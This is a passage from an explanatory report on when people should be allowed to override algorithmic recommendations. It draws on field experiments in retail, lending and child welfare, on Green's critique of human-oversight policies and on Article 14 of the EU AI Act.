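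Experts' private information has often been information that didn't fit into a database, but newer AI systems can read notes, images and conversations. Several results described earlier suggest that experts' advantage shrinks when the algorithm has more information. The credit slider improved payment mainly among companies with little public presence, and Alibaba's newer algorithm took over promoted products that had once needed buyers. In the inventory game, people with the final say still improved the language model's results, but less than they improved the simple formula's.

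In medicine, experts' advantage over an algorithm seems to depend on what information each has. Radiologists had useful information to add to an AI that had only the X-ray. When clinicians and a language model worked from the same written cases, letting the clinicians make the final decision brought no detectable improvement over the model alone. But written cases leave out what a doctor would learn by examining the patient or asking another question.

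Experts can keep their advantage even when an algorithm has more data. The Zhejiang lender's AI used thousands of variables, yet officers added more profit when an interview had revealed something those variables didn't contain. A language model could sort the officers' notes afterward, but an officer had to question the applicant first to get that information.

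## Changing the rules for overriding, or the recommendation itself

Companies have options between allowing every override and allowing none. For example, they can limit the number of overrides or ask experts what they know before the algorithm makes a recommendation. Which of these helps depends largely on why the experts override.

### Two cuts per vending machine

In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a limit on overrides at a Chinese retailer with more than 59,000 smart vending machines and about 4,000 products. An AI system decides how much of each product to restock. The researchers randomly assigned 553 workers to one of three rules.

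| Rule | Effect on inventory | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| No overrides | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| Free overrides | −1.95% | −1.19% |
| At most two downward overrides per machine | −1.28% | No harm |

Free overrides probably lost money. Suppose a machine holds stock worth 2,000 yuan and sells 1,000 yuan of goods a week at a 30% gross margin. Losing 1.19% of sales costs about 3.6 yuan a week in gross profit. Holding 1.95% less stock saves only about 0.2 yuan a week if holding stock costs 25% of its value a year, the figure the car-parts retailer used. On the same assumptions, the limited overrides save about 0.1 yuan a week, so their advantage over a complete ban is small unless lower stock also reduces waste or work.

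A limit helps only if workers keep their better overrides. Suppose a worker wants to cut the quantities of six products, and the cuts would change profit by +6, +3, −1, −3, −4 and −5 yuan. Making all six would lose 4 yuan. Under a limit of two, making the best two would gain 9 yuan, while picking two at random would lose 1.33 on average. The limit also gives the worker a reason to compare the cuts, because a doubtful one would then use up a place that a better one could have had.

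The results suggest that the vending workers in the limited group were selective about which products they overrode. They achieved about two thirds of the free group's inventory reduction. If their overrides had been a random two thirds of the free group's, sales should have fallen by about 0.8%. Zhao and colleagues also confirmed the better choice of products with the instrumental variables method described earlier.

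The gains were largest for experienced workers, growth-stage products and products with high incentives. Incentives matter because a quota lets workers rank overrides by their own priorities. A worker who earns little from a product's sales may use both cuts on the products that are heaviest to carry.

A quota works badly when one event makes many recommendations wrong at once. If a school closes for the holidays, the worker may need to cut the quantities of all 30 products in its machine, and a limit of two cuts leaves 28 overstocked. The company could instead give each worker 20 cuts to use across ten machines, but a worker could then use them all on the machine that is hardest to reach. Quotas are better suited to decisions where a missed correction does little harm. In a hospital, a quota could force a doctor who has used up the day's overrides to accept an unsafe prescription.

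Zalando's method blocks overrides based on their predicted quality, so it requires a forecast of each override's effect. A quota requires no such forecast, so it can allow an override whose merits only the worker can see. The two methods could be combined. In a simulation by Zhao and colleagues, a personalized version of the policy raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%, but nobody has tested it on real workers.

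### Recommending the box the packer will use

Alibaba's packers override the packing algorithm for 5.8% of packages, and roughly three quarters of the time they switch to a larger box. These switches are associated with a 50% increase in packing time, according to Imdahl's slides on the research. Sun and colleagues distinguish "information deviations", in which the packer has a better solution than the algorithm, from "complexity deviations", in which the packer cannot or will not follow a difficult instruction exactly. For instance, an order with many oddly shaped items may fit the prescribed box only if the packer arranges them perfectly.

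The researchers used machine learning to predict which packages a worker was likely to move to a larger box. They changed the instructions for those packages in advance rather than trying to stop packers from switching. The new algorithm prescribes a larger box for orders that are likely to confuse workers (Miller, 2020, *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*).

This saves the time a packer would waste on the small box, but it also wastes cardboard whenever the packer would have managed with the small one. Suppose a switch costs 3 cents in labor and the larger box costs 1 cent more. If $p$ is the probability that the packer would switch, prescribing the larger box is worthwhile when

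$$3p > 1-p$$

or $p$ is above 25%. Only about 4% of all packages end in a switch to a larger box, so prescribing larger boxes for everything would be wasteful. The algorithm has to find the packages where a switch is likely.

The field experiment ran from August 27 to September 9, 2018, with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, and randomly assigned each order to the old or the new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. (Sun and colleagues give the rates elsewhere as 30.1% and 24.5%, a drop of almost the same size.)

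Part of the fall in switching is automatic, because a packer who wanted the larger box is now told to use it. The time saved is better evidence that the new algorithm helped, and fewer switches don't seem to explain all of it. If a switch makes packing take 50% longer, a drop in switching from 29.5% to 23.8% should save only about 2.5% of packing time. Perhaps packers who would have stuck with the small box also work faster with more room.

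Both results apply only to targeted packages, so the saving across the whole warehouse was smaller. Miller reports that the algorithm could still save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year, because the time saved is worth more than the extra packaging costs.

The method is similar to the adherence-aware recommendations described earlier, but simpler, because one package doesn't affect the next. One weakness is that if packers choose larger boxes for their own convenience and the algorithm keeps learning from their choices, it could gradually start prescribing large boxes for orders that don't need them. When a packer uses a smaller box because the goods fold, the better response is to record which goods fold.

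#### Exaggerated advice and several options

An algorithm can also adjust its recommendations to account for people's inaction. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in *Management Science*, describes research by Garcia and colleagues on hotel managers who receive price recommendations but can easily leave prices unchanged. The algorithm exaggerates its recommendations so that managers update prices more often. For example, if the current price is 100 euros, the best price is 110 and a manager ignores any suggested change below 15, recommending 115 works better than recommending 110.

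The managers still changed prices too rarely, and the hotels lost revenue. Although the managers had useful private information, the harm from their inertia outweighed its benefit, and the researchers concluded that letting the algorithm set prices would be substantially better. Exaggeration also carries a risk that Alibaba's larger boxes don't, because a manager who notices it may start to give less weight to every recommendation, including the accurate ones.

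When experts have goals that the algorithm doesn't account for, it can offer several good options instead of one. The same overview describes how San Francisco's school district changed its start times this way. Officials explored thousands of near-optimal schedules and chose among them by considering transport costs, policy limits and the preferences of the people affected. The new schedule saves $5 million a year. If the algorithm had offered a single "best" schedule, officials with goals it had left out could only have accepted or overridden that schedule.

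### Asking experts before the algorithm decides

Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, tested the effect of using workers' opinions to help form the recommendation at a company that runs drink vending machines in the Tokyo area. Each week, the algorithm chose which products each machine should carry, then used the sales to update its estimates. According to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023), the algorithm increased revenue in simulations but not in the field, because workers mostly didn't follow it.

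The workers had incentives to increase sales, so different goals don't fully explain their reluctance. HKUST (2022), an earlier summary, reports that workers mainly blamed the extra work and that high performers were more likely to ignore the advice.

Kawaguchi then asked workers to predict the sales of new products and used their answers as the algorithm's starting values. A simple way to do this is to treat a worker's prediction $m$ as if it were $k$ weeks of sales data. After $n$ real weeks with average sales of $\bar{s}$, the estimate is

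$$\frac{k\,m + n\,\bar{s}}{k+n}$$

If a worker predicts that a new tea will sell 30 cans a week, the algorithm can treat that prediction as four weeks of data. If the tea then sells 22 cans a week, the estimate falls to 26 after four weeks and about 23 after 36. The worker's opinion has the most influence when the algorithm has no data of its own, and has less influence if sales contradict it.

On average, workers became slightly more willing to follow the algorithm once it used their forecasts, and high performers became more likely to follow it than others. The increase may be partly mechanical, because an algorithm that uses a worker's forecast will more often recommend what the worker would have done anyway. Asking for forecasts also doesn't reduce the additional work of changing the products in a machine.

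#### What to ask for

As described earlier, asking experts for an adjustment usually works better than asking them for a complete forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, by Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, also shows when the difference is large.

To see why, let demand be $a + u$, where the algorithm can work out $a$ from public data and only the expert knows about $u$. If the expert gives a complete forecast, the algorithm can subtract $a$, but what remains is $u$ plus two random errors, one from using the public data and one from judging the private information. If the expert gives only an adjustment, the first error never enters. When the algorithm gives the answer the best possible weight, the average squared error of the final forecast is

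$$\frac{V_u V_e}{V_u + V_e}$$

where $V_u$ is the variance of $u$ and $V_e$ the total variance of the errors in the answer. With $V_u = 100$, ignoring the expert gives an error of 100.

| Variance of the expert's errors | Error after asking for a forecast | Error after asking for an adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 300 on public data, 50 on private information | 78 | 33 |
| 0 on public data, 50 on private information | 33 | 33 |
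| 300 on public data, 1,000 on private information | 93 | 91 |

The choice of question matters most when the expert uses public data inconsistently but judges private information well. It makes no difference for an expert who uses the public data perfectly, and little for one who can't judge the private information. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

Two other studies in the *Management Science* special issue also support using human judgment as an input. In one, Kesavan and colleagues ran a large field experiment at an American car-parts chain and found that letting people adjust the forecasts fed into an inventory algorithm raised profit by 4.92% on average. The adjustments helped most for products with high margins, little sales history or large suppliers.

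That contrasts with the loss from buyers' overrides in the other car-parts experiment. The decisions were different, so the contrast doesn't prove that adjusting inputs is better than overriding outputs. But it might be, because a planner who expects 20% more demand can raise the forecast by 20% and leave the algorithm to work out how much spare stock to hold. If the planner changes the order directly, they have to work that out too.

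The other study, by Flicker, tests a method called FIND, which corrects a manager's forecast for bias and converts it into a range of likely demand. If demand averaged 130 in past weeks when a manager predicted 150, the computer should plan around 130 the next time the manager says 150. FIND outperformed both managers' own orders and algorithms in eight experiments. In some of them, the private information was an image or a sound, which a manager may find hard to turn into a number of units.

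### Letting people change the advice a little

A company that wants people to use an algorithm voluntarily may have to accept some bad overrides. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict high-school students' scores on a math test from nine facts about each student. Participants could use a statistical model's forecasts instead of their own, and knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first study, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could change each one by up to 10 percentiles.

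How much people could change the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose it, as long as they could change them a little. In a second study, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. The share was 71% when they could change them by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% when they could change them by up to 2.

A third study compared the accuracy of the different arrangements. In its second round, participants chose how to make their forecasts.

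| How participants made their forecasts | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model with changes of up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model with unlimited changes | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

The difference between the first two rows isn't statistically significant, so limited changes were neither detectably worse nor detectably better than the model alone. People chose their own method, which could distort the comparison. But when the researchers assigned methods at random in the first round, unlimited changes again did significantly worse than the model alone, and limited changes did not.

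Combining these errors with the adoption rates from the first study gives a rough idea of the trade-off. If 32% of people use an unchangeable model and the rest rely on themselves, the average error is

$$0.32 \times 18.2 + 0.68 \times 24.5 = 22.5$$

If 76% use a model they can change slightly, the average error is about 19.5. Even if those people's changes were as bad as unlimited ones, the average error would be only 21.3. So allowing bad overrides can be worthwhile if it gets more people to use the model. But an employer that can require everyone to use the model unchanged gets an error of 18.2 and doesn't need to allow overrides, unless the requirement makes staff unhappy enough to resist. People who had to use the model unchanged were less satisfied, and only 12% of them chose that method for the next round, compared with 30% of those who had been able to change the forecasts.

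The participants had no private information, because the model used the same nine facts. Limiting the size of their changes therefore couldn't block anything useful. But a demand planner who knows that a festival will add 50 units couldn't make the full correction if the limit were 10. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A size limit also allows the small changes that Fildes and colleagues found least useful and blocks the large ones that helped most. A limit on the number of changes, as in the smart vending machines, allows large changes and reduces small ones if people save their overrides for big problems.

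#### When adoption isn't worth the overrides

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* found a much worse trade-off in a pricing experiment. On average, 53% of participants used the algorithm when they had to hand over all pricing decisions, and 82% did when they could override its recommendations. But when both firms in a market used it, each earned 120 points per round if the algorithm decided and about 69 if people could override it. It was much more common for both firms to use the algorithm when overrides were allowed, but the average market price was still lower, at about 2.2 instead of 2.95.

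A bad override spoiled one forecast in the test-score task, but in the pricing game it could set off a punishment that lasted several rounds. When the algorithm recommended the low punishment price, participants chose a higher one 32% to 43% of the time, which delayed the return to high prices. A little freedom to override is therefore safer when decisions are separate than when one affects the next. The pricing experiment didn't test a limit on the size of overrides, which might have prevented the worst of them.

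Sele and Chugunova found a smaller gain in adoption. In fall 2021, they asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, to predict other people's math scores with help from either a statistical model or equally accurate people. When the students couldn't adjust the advice, 66% chose the model. Allowing adjustments raised this by 7 percentage points, but the adjustments made predictions less accurate. The students were also a poor safeguard against the model's worst mistakes, because they were less likely to adjust the advice when its error was large, and changed it by less when they did.

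Letting people change an algorithm's recommendation can make them comfortable with a bad algorithm as well as a good one. In *Beware of artificial intelligence's ability before you trust them*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2021) showed people an algorithm's stock price forecasts and let them freely choose the final numbers. On average, people relied about equally on an algorithm that performed well and one that performed badly. A company should therefore check that its algorithm is better than its staff before giving them partial control to increase adoption.

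### Explanations, reasons and feedback

Telling people which facts an algorithm uses can reduce their errors, as *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* found. The evidence for explaining why an algorithm made a particular recommendation is weaker. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concluded from the evidence at the time that explanations and transparency didn't improve human oversight. It also cited research in which people paid more attention to the factors an algorithm highlighted. If an explanation highlights an applicant's debts, a loan officer may recheck them and spend less time on the business, where the officer might have learned something new.

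The later meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations either. In the loan experiment that Tian Lu discussed with ASU News, however, seeing the algorithm's reasoning helped evaluators choose what to override. *Introduction to the Special Issue* describes what is apparently the same experiment, by Wang and colleagues, which also varied how much information evaluators had. Evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone in all four combinations of explanation and information, so evaluators improved on the algorithm's results even without explanations.

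#### Making people give reasons

Evidence on requiring reasons for overrides is limited. The Zhejiang loan officers who wrote long comments added more profit, but they may have written more because they had learned more. Some physicians in the kidney trial seem to have deferred the alert to avoid giving a reason.

Like a quota, a required reason makes overriding less attractive, and may deter experts who aren't sure they are right. But the overrides that remain are the ones the expert cares about enough to write a sentence, which aren't necessarily the ones that help the company. If accepting a recommendation requires no reason, the rule also encourages over-reliance on the algorithm. One answer is to ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the expert overrides.

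Reasons for overriding may be more valuable to the people who maintain the algorithm. If 40 packers write that the goods fold, the company can add that fact to its data, and the next packer won't need to override.

#### Showing people their record

Telling people how accurate their decisions are can reduce their overconfidence. *Introduction to the Special Issue* describes an online experiment by Dargnies and colleagues with 754 managers. Telling managers how well they had made hiring decisions raised the share who delegated to an algorithm from 34% to 50%, while explaining the algorithm had little effect. Half of those given feedback still kept the decision, and feedback on overall accuracy doesn't show which overrides were mistakes. To identify those mistakes, a company needs to know what the recommendation would have achieved, which it could learn by blocking a few overrides at random.

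People may also need to use an algorithm on a fair mix of cases before they can judge it. *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption* studied a tool that helps salespeople at an online education company choose a teacher for a prospective student's trial class. According to CUHK Business School in Hong Kong, staff used it for only 20% of prospective students, mostly those unlikely to sign up.

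This selective use can make a good tool look bad. Suppose strong prospects sign up 30% of the time when a salesperson chooses the teacher and 32% when the tool does, while weak prospects sign up 10% and 12% of the time. A salesperson who uses the tool only for weak prospects sees it succeed 12% of the time, compared with 30% for their own choices, even though the tool does better with both groups. Kawaguchi noticed similar behavior in Tokyo, where workers avoided using the algorithm on busy vending machines.

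For three weeks, the company made some salespeople use the tool and others work without it. Over the following month, those who had been made to use it chose it 15.8 percentage points more often, including for stronger prospects. The researchers attribute this mainly to learning rather than habit. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* supports that explanation, reporting that people whose sales had improved more during the three weeks tended to use the tool more afterward. The 15.8-point gain is in use, not sales, and the tool's performance was "comparable or possibly even superior" to manual selection. Forcing people to use a worse tool could teach them to avoid it, but customers would be worse off while they learned.

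Who sees the feedback also affects how people override. *Barriers to AI Adoption* describes a field experiment in which 450 remote workers, who hoped for a contract extension, sorted images with AI recommendations. They followed the AI less often when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it, and their performance fell, even though they knew the evaluator's job was to assess their accuracy. A manager who publishes each expert's override rate could therefore encourage bad overrides by people who want to look independent. Showing experts privately how their overrides turned out avoids some of that pressure.

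### Matching remedies to causes

A remedy can fail because it treats the wrong cause. Explaining the packing algorithm won't help if a packer already understands it and wants to save effort, and giving that packer more control would make things worse. When workers' goals differ from their employer's, changing incentives is a more direct remedy. In an experiment by Greiner and colleagues, people relied more on an algorithm's estimates of Airbnb prices when their pay depended on performance. But the wrong incentive can cause bad overrides, as the American bank's bonus for loan volume did.

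| Cause of overrides | Remedy | Best evidence | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | Collect it as an input, and tell experts what the algorithm already uses | Adjusting forecast inputs raised profit by 4.92% | The information arrives after the algorithm has decided |
| Noise | Limit the number of overrides | Zhao and colleagues: less inventory with no harm to sales | One event makes many recommendations wrong |
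| Instructions that are hard to follow | Predict the override and change the recommendation | Sun and colleagues: packing time fell by 4.5% on targeted packages | Workers teach the algorithm bad habits |
| Different goals | Change incentives, or offer several good options | Performance pay increased reliance on advice | The incentive rewards the wrong thing |
| Algorithm aversion | Allow small changes | Dietvorst and colleagues: adoption rose from 32% to 76% | The algorithm is poor, or one bad change leads to others |
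| Missing feedback | Have people use the tool on all kinds of cases for a while | Later use rose by 15.8 percentage points | The tool is worse than the people |

Experts doing the same job may also override for different reasons. Krakowski and colleagues, also in the special issue, ran a field experiment at a pharmaceutical company. Salespeople did better with an AI system when the company adapted their training, incentives and decision-making authority to how they think. Without that adaptation, the AI could make them perform worse than before.

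## The case for keeping a human veto that costs performance

Suppose a company has measured the system effect of discretion and found that overrides cost it 1% of its profit. It seems to follow that the company should make the algorithm's recommendations binding. (*Veto* here is another word for discretion.) That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. Overrides lower the average result.
2. The measured result captures what matters.
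3. Nobody can pick out the good overrides in advance.
4. The algorithm will go on working as it did in the test.
5. Nothing else justifies letting a person override it.

If all five premises are true, the recommendations should be binding. A company that rejects one of them has a reason to keep a veto, but the kind of veto depends on which premise it rejects.

### Do overrides lower the result that matters?

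The average effect of overrides differs across operations, finance and healthcare, so a company can't conclude from someone else's experiment that overrides lower its own results. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides a counterexample from child protection. It reports a randomized trial with 4,681 children in an American county, where small teams of social workers decide within minutes which reported families to investigate. For randomly selected families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of entering foster care, calculated by a logistic regression on past child-welfare records. The workers were free to ignore the score. Children in these families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families than before.

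That result compares workers who had the tool with workers who didn't. To estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, Grimon and Mills supposed that the agency investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, about the share that the teams investigated. They also assumed, in the algorithm's favor, that skipping a child whom workers had investigated would have left the child no worse off. Workers with the tool still did better than this best case for the algorithm, but the difference was not statistically significant.

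A defender of binding recommendations can reply that the premise that a veto hurts performance is about one company at a time. If a retailer has randomized its buyers' right to override and found that it hurt performance, the performance of social workers elsewhere doesn't change that result.

The retailer may still have measured the wrong thing. In the child-protection trial, the algorithm predicted foster care, while the workers seem to have also considered whether another visit would help. A child with a high score may not benefit from another visit, since 30% of the children with the highest scores had already been investigated in the previous year. Following the scores alone would also have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers without the tool did. Grimon and Mills found no sign that following the scores alone would have reduced harm to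 those children more than the workers with the tool did.

One reply is to measure whatever is missing from the comparison and include it. Ben Green of the University of Michigan goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, arguing that an agency should change or stop using an algorithm that ignores something essential to a decision. These remedies work for considerations that someone can list beforehand, but less well for those that nobody thinks of until an unusual case comes up.

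Zalando's forecasts and the limit on vending-machine overrides show that companies can sometimes pick out the good overrides. A company that loses 1% from all overrides might therefore lose nothing from a narrower veto. Grimon and Mills tested the reverse idea, a rule that would force workers to investigate every child with a very high score. Among children with a score of 20 whom workers didn't investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and only 0.1 above with it. That drop was significant only at the 10% level, but it suggests that workers with the tool were already finding most of the children the rule would protect.

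However, if the forecasts behind Zalando's prices failed, a filter based on the same forecasts could block the overrides that would correct the prices.

### When scores are wrong

A test measures how well an algorithm performs under the conditions at the time. If a data feed later fails or customers change their habits, a company that treats the algorithm's recommendations as binding would carry out every wrong one.

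De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a real fault of this kind at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county gave its hotline staff a tool that uses administrative records to predict whether a child will enter foster care or be reported again. It gives each case a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of foster care is high enough, the tool also labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, although staff can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

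A technical fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. Most errors were small, but some added or removed the mandatory label. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the decisions staff had made up to December 2017.

| What the tool showed | Share of cases that staff investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory label, all cases | 66% |
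| Mandatory label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Staff were less likely to follow the mandatory label when it was wrong, and they investigated many of the cases that the tool had scored too low. Those investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Among investigated cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, more than half of those whose correct score was higher than the displayed one led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

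Staff did take the tool into account. Among cases whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterward.

This is good evidence that a veto can limit the damage from a faulty algorithm, but the protection was partial. Staff declined to investigate 43% of the cases mistakenly labeled mandatory, so more than half still led to an investigation. Staff also declined 34% of all cases labeled mandatory, so much of the overriding would probably have happened without the fault. Some of the mislabeled families may have needed a visit anyway, since a correct score just below the cutoff is still high.

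The staff also had advantages that many experts lack. They heard the allegations themselves, could look up the correct records, and had learned to do the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. Staff apparently didn't realize that the tool was faulty. They used other information to make better decisions about individual families, but that didn't alert the county to the problem.

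One can reply that software would catch such a fault with less loss of performance, since a sudden run of zeros is easy to detect automatically. A company could also keep the power to switch the whole system off without letting staff override individual recommendations, which would barely affect performance in a normal year. But someone has to notice the failure and then do the work by hand, which may be difficult for staff who have only carried out an algorithm's recommendations for five years.

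### What a veto is worth as insurance

A veto that lowers profit in normal years can still pay for itself if it prevents enough damage in a bad one. Suppose it costs a company 1% of its profit every year. If the algorithm failed, the company would lose 40% of that year's profit, but overrides would prevent half of the loss. If $p$ is the yearly chance of failure, the veto pays on average when

$$p \times 0.5 \times 40\% > 1\%$$

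or $p$ is above 5%. More generally, if the veto costs $c$, a failure costs $L$ and people prevent a share $s$ of that loss, the break-even chance of failure is

$$p^* = \frac{c}{sL}$$

The answer depends heavily on the share that people prevent:

| Share of the loss prevented | Yearly chance of failure above which the veto pays |
|---|---|
| 10% | 25% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 75% | 3.3% |
| 100% | 2.5% |

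If people would prevent less than 2.5% of the loss, the veto wouldn't pay even if the algorithm failed every year.

A trial is unlikely to show whether the chance of failure is above the threshold. If that chance is 5% a year, a two-year trial would have about a 90% chance of passing without a failure. The company would then have an accurate measure of how much the veto reduces performance, but would know almost nothing about its benefit.

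The share of a loss that a veto prevents is also hard to estimate. The Allegheny staff rejected 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels. If a veto prevented the same share of a loss, the threshold would be 5.8%. But the 43% counts cases rather than harm, and it comes from a single fault that was mostly mild.

Studies of over-reliance don't show what share of an AI's mistakes people catch. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, and over-reliance accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Suppose the clinicians made 22 errors, 10 of them by accepting a mistake of the AI's. If the AI made 20 mistakes in total, the clinicians caught half of them. If it made 100, they caught 90%. Over-reliance would account for 45.5% of the clinicians' errors in either case.

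People probably prevent more of the loss when a failure is obvious. Almost anyone would question a textbook priced at $23 million, but an experienced loan officer could take months to notice that a credit model has slowly become too generous. People may also prevent less of the loss as they get used to a reliable algorithm and stop checking it.

The company should count only the losses that its other safeguards would not prevent. If automatic monitoring would already prevent 40% of the loss, a failure would cost 24% of profit instead of 40%. A veto that halves the remaining loss would save 12% of profit, so the threshold rises from 5% to 8.3%.

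A company might reasonably keep a veto that loses money on average. If the algorithm has a 3% chance each year of a failure that cuts profit by 40%, and people prevent half of that loss, the veto saves an average of 0.6% of profit a year. If the veto costs 1% of profit a year, its net cost is 0.4%. A company that couldn't repay its debts after a 40% fall in profit might accept that cost, just as people buy fire insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

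### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Some reasons for a veto don't depend on average results or on insurance. A defendant may have a claim to a decision from someone who can consider their particular circumstances, and a human reviewer can hear an objection that the algorithm's designers never expected. It is therefore plausible that only average results and insurance can justify a veto over a list of slow-selling car parts, but much less plausible for a prison sentence. A veto satisfies the defendant's claim only if the person with the veto considers the case.

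Green, who examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on government algorithms, doubts that this happens reliably. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. According to Green, they all rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, but most of the evidence suggests that people follow bad recommendations and override good ones. For example, police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate.

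It may be unreasonable to ask agency staff to check an algorithm's predictions. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and checking a prediction can be harder than making one from scratch.

Green's other objection is that human oversight shifts blame. Detroit police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators made a mistake, but the department's leaders had chosen to give them such an unreliable tool.

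A promise of human oversight can also make a doubtful algorithm seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

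Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should justify its use in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then obtain public approval. Green would leave decisions mainly to an algorithm only if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion.

#### Replies to Green

The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Green acknowledged the Allegheny study as an exception, and the later child-protection trial is another favorable case. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real settings. But weak evidence that oversight fails doesn't show that the policies work, and some of Green's evidence does come from working police officers and judges.

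Who is to blame for a bad decision is a separate question from whether a veto prevents harm. An agency can let its staff override recommendations and still hold its leaders responsible for choosing the algorithm. If the recommendations were binding, staff would be harder to blame, but they also couldn't correct the algorithm's mistakes.

Green responds that even people who caught every error couldn't make an unjust system just, and that their success would make the system harder to oppose. Letting officers override facial recognition, for example, doesn't address the objection that the police shouldn't use it at all.

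Green's demand for evidence before adoption is compatible with keeping a veto, but the test has to include cases where the algorithm fails. An experiment with a working algorithm would measure the 1% loss in performance but not the protection the veto provides when the algorithm is wrong. Deliberately showing staff wrong scores for real families would be unethical, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out. An agency could instead insert faulty recommendations into past cases and count how many its staff catch. Staff may behave differently when no child is at risk, but this would still be better than guessing the share of errors they catch.

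### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

In some decisions, the law may settle whether to keep a veto. The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, and Article 14 requires providers to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

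- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output, "in any particular situation"
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Article 26 also requires organizations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

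None of these duties applied yet in late 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements were late. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028 to those covered by product-safety law. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such changes.

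The earlier date matters most for finance. Systems that judge individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). In healthcare, the later date covers AI that serves as a safety component in a medical device (Osborne Clarke, *Artificial intelligence*). An algorithm that orders brake pads would normally fall into neither group.

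A bank can't escape the rules for high-risk AI systems by having a loan officer approve each decision. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't stop a system from being high-risk. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk, and guidance on how to comply is due later. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one harmonized standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published.

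#### Is a right to override enough?

A right to override doesn't satisfy Article 14 by itself. It is only one of the five abilities the article lists, and the article requires oversight to be effective. If a doctor may reject an AI's diagnosis but has ten seconds per scan and doesn't know where the AI tends to fail, the doctor can rarely use that right effectively.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a warning in the instructions about over-reliance wouldn't be enough, and that providers should have to show that their measures against it work. Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to be hard to enforce, because one bad decision rarely proves over-reliance and in many cases nobody knows what the right decision would have been. Experts might have to look for indirect signs, such as time stamps showing that someone approved decisions too quickly to have read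 them.

They also warn that a provider might play it safe by designing a system that encourages people to override too much, because Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not algorithm aversion. The resulting mistakes would harm the organization using the system and the people it wrongly refused loans or treatment.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Green argues that an organization could avoid this restriction, at least on a literal reading, by adding a person who approves everything. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more demanding because it specifies what the person overseeing the system must be able to do.

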